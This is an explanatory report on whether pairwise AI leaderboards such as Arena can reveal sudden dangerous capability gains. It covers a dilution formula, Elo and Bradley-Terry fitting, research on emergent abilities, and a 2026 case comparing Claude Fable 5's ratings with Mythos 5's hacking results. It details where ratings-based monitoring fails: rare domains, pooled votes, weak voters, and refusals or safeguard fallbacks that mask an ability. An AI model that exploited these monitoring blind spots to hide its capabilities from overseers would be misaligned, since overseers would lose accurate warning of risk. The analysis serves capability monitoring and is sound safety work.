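# Detecting sudden dangerous capability gains in pairwise AI ratings

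## How pairwise ratings work and which sudden gains matter

A pairwise rating summarizes an AI model's record in head-to-head comparisons with other models. In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt or attempt the same task, and a person or an automated judge picks the better result or declares a tie. Statistical methods turn many such comparisons into one number per model. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which is now a company.

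Votes arrive on Arena every day, so its ratings might give early warning when a model suddenly becomes much better at something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. A monitor would want to know whether the model's rating would move enough to notice, how soon, and how often false alarms would occur. The example used throughout is an ability that decides the outcome of 1% of comparisons (its domain share). The model's win rate against an equal opponent jumps from 50% to 80% in those comparisons and doesn't change in the other 99%.

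### From votes to a rating

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, set out, every competitor has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A competitor three times as strong as its opponent wins three contests in four. Logarithms turn the ratio of strengths into a difference of ratings. Leaderboards usually print that difference on the scale of the Elo system from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

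P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's rating minus B's rating.

| Rating gap (points) | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 241 | 80% |

Near the middle of the curve, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. The last row shows the running example, in which the model has gained 241 points on 1% of comparisons. Only a little of that gain reaches the overall rating, and the exact amount has to be calculated separately.

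The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions. The leaderboard's operator must therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average rating to zero or assigning one model a chosen rating. A score of 1,500 describes how a model performs relative to the others on the list and doesn't correspond to a fixed level of skill.

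A form of logistic regression fits the ratings by finding the values that make the recorded results most probable. In the basic version, the best fit makes each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equal to its actual number of wins. A win on a limerick therefore counts the same as a win on a software exploit.

The Elo rating in its original sense comes from a running update. After each contest,

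new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability from the formula above, and K scales the change in rating. A win over an equal opponent adds 16 points when K is 32 and 2 points when K is 4.

Elo's update and a Bradley-Terry fit share the same win-probability formula but treat time differently. Elo's update gives recent contests more weight, because chess players improve and decline. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all votes at once, regardless of order. Arena started with running Elo updates but dropped them, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), because the ratings varied too much and no value of K kept them stable while still letting strong newcomers rise quickly. For a while LMSYS shuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the resulting scores. It then switched to refitting Bradley-Terry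 to the whole history, arguing that it had every vote and that most models do not change. In the same post, LMSYS acknowledged that companies can alter their hosted models without notice.

How quickly a rating reflects a sudden change in a model depends on how the rating is calculated. If a model changes while its opponents stay fixed at about its own level, an Elo rating with K at 4 covers half the distance to the new level in about 120 contests. Even when nothing changes, that rating varies around the true value with a standard deviation of about 19 points. With K at 32, it covers half the distance in only 15 contests, but the standard deviation rises to about 53 points (all figures are the author's calculations). A Bradley-Terry refit is far steadier, but it still counts votes from before the change, so a changed model's rating lies somewhere between its old and new levels. Arena's scores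 are still called "Elo", but they keep only the Elo scale.

### Arena as it runs today

A visitor to Arena submits a prompt, receives answers from two randomly selected anonymous models and picks a favourite (Willison, 2025). Arena has separate leaderboards for text, images, web search, web development and other uses. In June 2026 it added one for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The agent leaderboard uses signals from the models' behaviour as well as preferences.

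Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules for listing models. A model gets a public score once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Developers may also enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, several variants at a time. Arena then privately reports the results to the developer and removes the model. If the developer later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The first votes on a new model may therefore predate its release by weeks, but the public sees a score only after release.

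The same policy also governs how models are paired. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Arena typically selects public models with equal probability but adjusts the selection to improve users' experience and protect the integrity of the ranking. It also retires models, for example when a newer one in the same series appears. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it makes it harder to measure progress against fixed reference points.

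Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, so that the most-sampled models don't dominate the fit. This widens the confidence intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboards, computes 95% intervals from a formula and can adjust for the style of an answer. Arena has changed its methods many times, so a later check has to separate the effects of those changes from changes in the models.

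The width of an interval depends mostly on the number of votes. The 95% interval is roughly ±681 points divided by the square root of the number of votes (author's calculation). This assumes that the opponents are about as strong as the model, that their ratings are known, and that votes are independent with no ties. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the interval is ±22 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes nearly 19,000 votes.

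Published figures come close to this rule. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet, gives these scores among the top ten of the overall board for 16 to 22 November 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
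| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |

The top ten models are within 26 points of each other, so the leader should beat the tenth-placed model in about 54% of contests. Ranks are not very informative when scores are this close, so Arena prints a rank spread next to each rank. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Claude Fable 5.2 is in seventh place, and the upper end of its interval is 1512. Only the top two models have intervals entirely above that, so its true rank could be as high as third.

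### The same formula with a question as the opponent

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the second competitor with a test question. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks. They model a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope specific to the benchmark, and σ is the logistic curve that underlies Bradley-Terry. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had no benchmarks in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model from the research group Epoch AI, uses this approach on a rescaled range. Ho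 and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests geography from images. An ECI score can therefore miss a gain in a single ability for much the same reason an Arena rating can, although it avoids the noise of human votes.

### Where a sudden gain can occur

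Some gains happen between training checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. At that stage, nobody outside the company can vote on the model unless the developer submits a checkpoint for anonymous testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, within a few days in August 2026, internal evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, pointed to large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and the company concluded that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk. The announcement gives no scores by checkpoint, so it is unclear how abrupt the gain was.

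Developers follow other curves during training, above all pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. If a model learned to find security flaws at that stage, the loss curve would not show it.

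A gain can also appear between one release and the next. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In these exercises, contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden tokens. If the exercise is treated as an opponent of fixed strength, the gain is about 370 Elo points (author's calculation), compared with 241 in the running example. On a leaderboard, the newer model appears as a new entry, so no existing rating jumps. The monitor has to check whether the new model is rated further above its predecessors than the trend would suggest.

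The hardest gains to notice are those within a served system whose name stays the same. A served system includes the model and its safeguards, settings, tools and routing (the rules that decide which model handles a request), and a company can change any of these overnight. On 27 June 2023 OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 switched automatically from the March version to the June version, and Arena had been pooling the votes for both. When LMSYS separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. The pooled rating had hidden this decline and would have hidden a gain in the same way. LMSYS also could not tell immediately whether the model was responsible, because the users or their prompts might have changed over the summer and the March version had never been compared with the models added after July. LMSYS put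 the March version back online, collected 1,000 new votes and found that its performance had not dropped. The same change of versions barely affected GPT-3.5's rating (1106 against 1112).

### Level, rate and a single ability

The form of a gain matters as much as its setting. A jump in level is a single step upward, after which progress resumes at its former pace. A faster rate of progress has no such step, but each new release improves on the last by more than releases used to. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year. A one-off jump of 10 followed by normal growth would put it 20 points higher after a year, and so would a doubling of the rate. Before then, the index is higher with the jump. By the end of the second year, it has gained 30 points with the jump and 40 with the doubled rate.

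The slope ratio is the rate of progress after a supposed break divided by the rate before it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a ratio of two as part of one of its thresholds, meaning that one year must bring the progress that two years would have brought at the old pace. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (compute and better algorithms together) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81, not 18. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether such a doubling has happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for those conclusions. Whether an index such as the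 ECI can reveal such a break is a question for trend analysis.

In the running example, the model suddenly improves at only one ability. It writes essays, plans holidays and answers medical questions as it did before, but has become much better at something few people ask for. An average over all uses barely changes, even if the ability has gone from useless to expert. This kind of jump can happen in any of the settings above, and ratings are worse at showing it than any other kind.

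### What makes a gain dangerous

Most sudden gains are harmless. A gain matters for safety when it carries a model past a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a higher Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets.

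Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies when a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, for novel weapons, applies when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whose scarcity now limits such programmes.

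Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Unlike the other criteria, which describe what a model can do, this last one concerns the speed of progress.

Crossing the High capability threshold triggers security controls and, when OpenAI deploys the model externally, safeguards against misuse in both biology and cybersecurity, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did so because of evidence that Astra might have crossed a threshold,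 a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and the rapid progress of its research. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and extended its monitoring. Two weeks after that statement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical designation, the company's first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

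A danger threshold is defined by things outside the models, such as hardened systems or scarce experts, whereas a rating only compares models with each other. If every leading model learned to write working exploits in the same month, they would all have crossed a threshold, but their ratings might not change. A model can also gain 30 points because voters like its tone. No Arena score therefore marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. To find that point, a monitor has to test the dangerous ability directly or build comparisons around it.

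Regular evaluations have a fair chance of catching a slow gain before it crosses a dangerous threshold, but an abrupt gain may cross it between two evaluations. Until the next evaluation, the model runs under safeguards that its developer chose for a weaker system. An alarm from pairwise comparisons is valuable to the extent that it shortens this period.

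## Calculate how much of a capability jump reaches the rating

### The dilution formula

A leaderboard gives each model a single rating, even though the model is better at some things than at others. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fitted rating depends on the model's win rates for different kinds of prompt only through their average. A jump in one ability can therefore change the rating only by changing that average.

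Suppose the ability decides a share s of comparisons, and the model's win rate in those comparisons changes by Δp. Nothing changes elsewhere, so the overall win rate changes by s × Δp. Dividing by the slope of the Elo curve turns this into points. At a win rate of p, the slope is p(1 − p) × ln(10)/400 per point. At 50% that is 0.00144, and one divided by 0.00144 is about 695. So for opponents close to the model's own level,

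rating shift ≈ 695 × domain share × change in win rate.

In the running example, the domain share is 0.01 and the win rate in that domain rises by 0.30. The overall win rate goes from 50% to 50.3%, and the rating rises by 695 × 0.003, or about 2.1 points. The model has gained 241 points at the dangerous ability, but less than a hundredth of that gain reaches the leaderboard.

Taking 1% of 241 gives a similar answer, 2.4 points, but this shortcut fails for larger gains. Frick and colleagues note that an average of ratings has no simple relationship to win rates. If a model went from winning half of its comparisons in the domain to winning all of them, its rating there would be infinite, but its overall rating would rise by only 3.5 points. That is the maximum gain from a domain that makes up 1% of comparisons and in which the model starts level with its opponents. The table gives the shift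 for other domain shares (author's calculations, from the exact curve).

| Domain share | Shift if the domain win rate goes from 50% to 80% | Shift if it goes from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 17 |
| 10% | 21 | 35 |
| 25% | 53 | 89 |
| 100% | 241 | no limit |

The 0.6% row matches a real category, queries in the database language SQL. Frick and colleagues found that these made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts and so had little influence on the ranking. A stable ranking for SQL alone would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total. The running example assumes 1%, which may be too high, since requests to break into a hardened network are probably rarer than database questions.

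A shift of 2.1 points is smaller than the uncertainty Arena publishes. In the first week of September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at ±5 points after 27,189 votes. Over that many votes, the jump in the running example would add about 82 wins. Chance alone makes the number of wins vary with a standard deviation of about 82 (author's calculation, assuming independent votes and no ties), so the dangerous model would look like an unchanged model that had been slightly lucky.

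A few votes can still change a model's rank. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing just three of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model. Those three votes were chosen for having the greatest influence on a very close contest, and changing 30 randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall order. A capability jump resembles the random case because it turns scattered losses into wins against whichever opponents happen to come up. It might move a model past a neighbour it was already tied with, but ordinary noise might do the same, so a change of rank is a poor sign of a jump.

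The formula also treats the domain share as constant, but the share depends on what users choose to ask. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to redundant prompts, so a kind of question gains weight just because many people submit it. If the share of hacking prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the same jump would raise the rating by 10 points.

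### How Elo updates and refits delay the shift

The dilution formula gives the rating's eventual level. The rating method affects how quickly the rating reaches that level and how much it fluctuates on the way.

When a model's running Elo rating is g points below its true level, and its opponents are fixed and equal to it in strength, the model wins more often than its rating implies, by about 0.00144 × g. Each contest therefore closes, on average, a fraction K × 0.00144 of the gap. With K at 32, that fraction is 4.6%, and halving the gap takes about 15 contests. With K at 4, it is 0.58%, and halving the gap takes about 120 contests.

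K also determines the noise. Each result moves the rating up or down by about K/2 points, and the pull back towards the true level limits the resulting noise to a standard deviation of about 9.3 × √K points (53 for K = 32, 19 for K = 4). The rating's speed is proportional to K and its noise to √K, so halving the noise makes the rating take four times as many contests to respond. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post that quotes code from Arena's old notebook, shows a default K of 4. At that setting the noise is about nine times the 2.1-point shift. Reducing the noise to 2 points would require a K of about 0.046, and half of the shift would then take about 10,500 contests to appear (author's calculations).

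These figures depend on the opponents being fixed and equal. In an ordinary Elo league, the opponent's rating also moves after every contest, which adds noise and absorbs a little of the change. Unequal opponents slow the correction: if the model wins 76% of its contests, the gap closes about a quarter more slowly. The trade-off between speed and noise still holds for whole leagues. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) prove bounds in which both the speed of convergence and the remaining variance grow in proportion to the step size. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the long-run distribution of ratings narrows to the true values as K goes to zero. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti also show that averaging an Elo rating over time brings it close to the true value, but in a monitor, a long average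 brings back the delay that a large K was meant to remove.

Arena describes the choice in similar terms, saying that a score updated after each vote adapts when the data change but never converges, while a score fitted to the whole batch converges but doesn't adapt. LMSYS made Elo scores stable by shuffling the votes, which discarded their order, the only evidence of when a model changed.

A Bradley-Terry refit pools old and new votes. As long as the opponents are near the model's level, the fitted rating is roughly the average of the old and new levels, weighted by the number of votes at each. Suppose a model with 27,189 votes improves overnight by 50 points across all its uses. After 3,000 new votes, its rating has risen by only 5 points, because the new votes are 9.9% of the total. Half of the change appears after 27,189 new votes, and nine-tenths after about 245,000. In IT之家's tables,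 Claude Opus 4.6 (High) went from 72,099 votes in early September to 84,188 in the week ending 22 November, or about 1,100 a week. At that pace, 3,000 votes take almost three weeks and 27,189 take nearly six months (author's calculations).

Pooling stops being a problem when the changed system gets its own entry, as a new release normally does and as the two versions of GPT-4 did once LMSYS separated them. A monitor can also refit using only recent votes. With 3,000 votes, the interval is about ±12 points, so the 50-point change would stand out. The 2.1-point change in the running example would still be too small to detect. Pooling shrinks it to 0.2 points after 3,000 new votes, and discarding the old votes restores the 2.1 points but leaves an interval of about ±12 points, roughly six times the size of the change.

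### Shared gains, saturation, weak voters and refusals

The calculation so far assumes that only one model improves. Fang and colleagues point out that only differences between ratings count. A gain that every model shares therefore changes no ratings, because each model still wins half of its domain comparisons. If only half of the models improved, a leaderboard that holds its average constant would show them rising by about 1 point and the others falling by about 1 point, even though the others had not become worse (author's calculation).

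A shared gain becomes visible, subject to dilution, if the leaderboard keeps a reference model with fixed weights and settings, because the gap between its rating and those of the improving models then grows. The "grounded" version of Frick and colleagues' model instead ties ratings to an absolute level using Arena's "both bad" votes, because voters are more likely to call both answers bad when the two models are weaker. A gain by every model would then lower the share of "both bad" votes. This works only if voters don't raise their standards as the models improve.

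Because win rates saturate, a capability jump adds less to the overall rating of a model that already leads in the domain. Suppose a model wins 90% of its domain comparisons, is level with its opponents elsewhere, and then gains another 241 points in the domain. Its win rate there rises only to 97.3%, and its overall rating rises by 0.5 points instead of 2.1. A general lead has a milder effect. The same gain adds 1.6 points to the overall rating if the opponents are 200 points weaker at everything, and 3.0 if they are 200 points stronger (author's calculations). One-sided contests also provide little information about the size of the lead. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a vote is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model wins, as Oyarhoseini and colleagues set out. That is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.026 for one that the stronger model wins 97.3% of the time.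 Using stronger opponents restores the information, if any exist.

A capability gain affects votes only when the tasks are hard enough to separate the old ability from the new one and easy enough for the improved model to succeed. If a user asks for a fix to a simple login page and both models supply one that works, the vote won't reflect that one of them could also break into a bank. If a task is too hard for both models, both fail, and the voter chooses between them on tone or layout.

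Voters must then recognise the better answer. Few people can tell a working exploit from a plausible-looking one by reading it. Suppose expert judges would give the improved model 80% of domain comparisons, but only a third of voters can judge the answers and the rest choose at random. The observed win rate is then 60%, and the shift falls from 2.1 points to 0.7. Ties have the same effect as random choices, because Arena counted each as half a win when it adopted the Bradley-Terry model. If uninformed voters consistently preferred the more confident answer, the result could be worse than random. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing Elo-based evaluation for not accounting enough for differences in annotators' ability and proposes a method to address this. Giving more weight to skilled voters helps if there are some in the domain. Running the code removes the problem,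 because it shows whether the exploit works.

Refusals can hide even a large gain. A model served with strong safeguards may decline most hacking requests, and voters who wanted an answer will usually prefer an opponent that gave one. If the model refuses nine in ten domain prompts and loses all of those comparisons, the gain raises its win rate in the domain only from 5% to 8%, and its rating by about 0.2 points. The rating can even fall. If a developer notices the new ability and makes the model refuse every such request, its domain win rate drops from 50% to zero and its rating by 3.5 points, although the underlying model has become more dangerous (author's calculations). Refusals matter less if the opponents refuse too, or if the prompts are harmless tasks that need the same skill. To measure the ability itself, evaluators need access to a version without the safeguards.

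### When a jump would show clearly

By this formula, a 10-point shift requires the domain's share of comparisons multiplied by the change in win rate to reach about 1.4%. If an ability decides 5% of comparisons, the win rate in those comparisons must rise from 50% to 79%, but if it decides 20%, a rise to 57% is enough. A sudden improvement in general coding could produce a visible jump on a leaderboard with many programming prompts.

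A separate board for the domain removes the dilution. If the ability decides every comparison, the running example appears as a gain of 241 points, with an interval of ±22 at 1,000 votes. Large moves do occur on specialised boards. In early September 2026, IT之家 reported that a newcomer had entered Arena's front-end development board 109 points above the previous leader.

Better statistics can recover some detail from a general leaderboard. Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict a separate set of ratings for each prompt. These ratings revealed differences hidden by the overall ranking, such as OpenAI's o1-mini being much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. This approach suits stable strengths, for which there are plenty of votes. After a sudden change in a served system, 3,000 new votes include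 only about 30 from a domain with a 1% share, so even a good method has little data to learn from.

A dangerous gain can also coincide with a broad one. If a new model is better at most things, its rating may rise by 30 points, 2 of which come from the dangerous ability. Someone looking only at the overall rating cannot distinguish this model from one that gained 30 points by writing better essays.

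### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Dilution matters less if abilities grow slowly enough for regular tests to follow them. Researchers have disagreed about whether they do since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such an ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The 2022 paper's appendix lists 137 examples, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

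In the main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers create many of these jumps by choosing harsh metrics. Suppose a model must get five digits right to earn any credit for a sum. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The score accelerates even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models that had seemed unable to do the sums scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

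This is good evidence that many of the published jumps are due more to scoring than to learning. It is less reassuring about danger, because real attacks are often all-or-nothing too. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the model's chance of completing each one rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 11% to 60% (author's calculation, assuming independent steps), which is a real jump in risk for the network's owner. Scoring each step could give warning before the whole attack succeeds.

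Some jumps still appear under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using two such metrics. One was the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and the other was the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both showed performance rising sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

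*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. It suggests that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, roughly in order of how often each is useful. In the simplest version, learning a skill used on a fraction p of examples lowers the average loss by p times the improvement on those examples, which is the same arithmetic as the dilution formula. If the frequencies follow a power law, with a few common skills and many rare ones, the small drops add up to the smooth curve that developers observe.

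To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia family of language models, where loss on some words fell at one particular model size but loss on most words fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most words draws on many skills at once, though gradual learning of a single skill could produce similar curves. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but questions their timing, because the quanta model usually underestimates how steeply loss falls with further training steps.

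Later work examines single training runs more closely. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built internal features that had no visible effect on performance, then suddenly mastered the whole task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work showing that splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that are not visible in the average.

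In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. Their clearest exception is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Researchers measured this by comparing loss at the 500th token of a passage with loss at the 50th (a token is a word or part of one). The difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Researchers don't yet know how many other sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

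Barez and colleagues also describe a partial way to forecast such changes. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models, and the size of this effect can predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. However, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective. Researchers already knew which ability had appeared when they searched saved checkpoints for its precursors.

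Most of this dispute concerns changes during training or across model sizes, and a public leaderboard shows neither continuously. If a model's hacking skill grows a little every day over three months of training, the public still sees the whole gain at once, on the day of release. The jump in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores between two releases would have been just as abrupt for outsiders if the skill had grown smoothly in between. Smooth growth helps only the people who can test the checkpoints, so everyone else has to be ready for a jump.

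## Compare ratings with known capability changes in 2026

The dilution formula predicts that a large gain in a rare ability will barely change a model's rating on a general leaderboard. Two events at Anthropic in 2026 allow a rough check. In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as a model that is much better at hacking and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days later and brought it back on 1 July with stricter safeguards. Arena's users voted on it before the withdrawal and after the return.

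### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

The jump in hacking skill became public in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw in open-source software, given a rough description of it. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a score of 0.83 for that model and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model.

In a harder task, the model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and had to build an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits. The task was still easier than a real attack because the test setup left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos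 Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those bugs.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it has no public Arena rating. The nearest substitute is Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, but Anthropic provides it to vetted partners without the cyber safeguards. The table combines cyber results, mostly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with the Arena scores that IT之家 listed for 31 August to 6 September.

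| Model | Text board | Coding board | CyberGym | Working Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ± 4 | 1552 ± 6 | 67% | 2 in several hundred attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | outside the top ten | 1534 ± 6 | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (cyber results from Mythos 5) | 1507 ± 5 | 1551 ± 8 | 83.8% | 88.4% |

If each test counts as an opponent of fixed strength, Mythos 5 is about 160 Elo points stronger than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and about 760 points stronger than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox task (author's calculations). On the text board, Fable 5 leads Opus 4.6 by two points, with an uncertainty of about ±6 points. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of contests. By 22 November, when Fable 5 had 45,315 votes, the lead in IT之家's table had shrunk to one point.

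On the coding board, Opus 4.8 is 18 points below Opus 4.6, well outside the margin of error, although it did better on CyberGym.

Later releases show the same pattern. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, yet in early September Opus 5's text rating was 12 points below Opus 4.6's. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5's cyber performance, but its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.6 were both rated 1503 in November. These releases add less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from one developer and Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5.

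### Which system the voters rated

Arena's voters never had access to Mythos 5's hacking skill. In Fable 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. If the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it on most interfaces. Anthropic tested these safeguards on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 reached full code execution on more than half of them without safeguards, but the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts when the safeguards were on. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to another model.

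*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Arena's changelog doesn't record which setting it used, so a voter who asked for an exploit may have seen Opus 4.8's answer or no answer. The next table gives Fable 5's implied lead over Opus 4.6 in each case. The author's calculations assume that hacking decides 1% of comparisons, that voters judge the answers correctly, and that Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are otherwise equal to each other and to their opponents.

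| Response to hacking prompts | Expected lead over Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5's own answer | 1.5 to 3.5 points |
| Opus 4.8's answer | about 1 point |
| A refusal every time | −3.5 points |

The observed lead of 2 ± 6 points fits all three rows, so the text board could not have distinguished an expert hacker from a model that refuses every hacking request. The comparison also doesn't show whether dilution or the safeguards kept the rating flat, since either alone would have been enough.

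For some purposes, the served system is the right one to rate. If Anthropic is correct about the safeguards, an ordinary user gets no more hacking help from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8. But a rating of the served system leaves out part of the risk, because Anthropic has a stronger model, some partners use it, and others could gain access to it by bypassing the safeguards.

Benchmark testers had a similar problem, and some handled it by publishing two scores. Vals AI, a testing company, first let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, then counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th. Its score on the company's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

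### The July return

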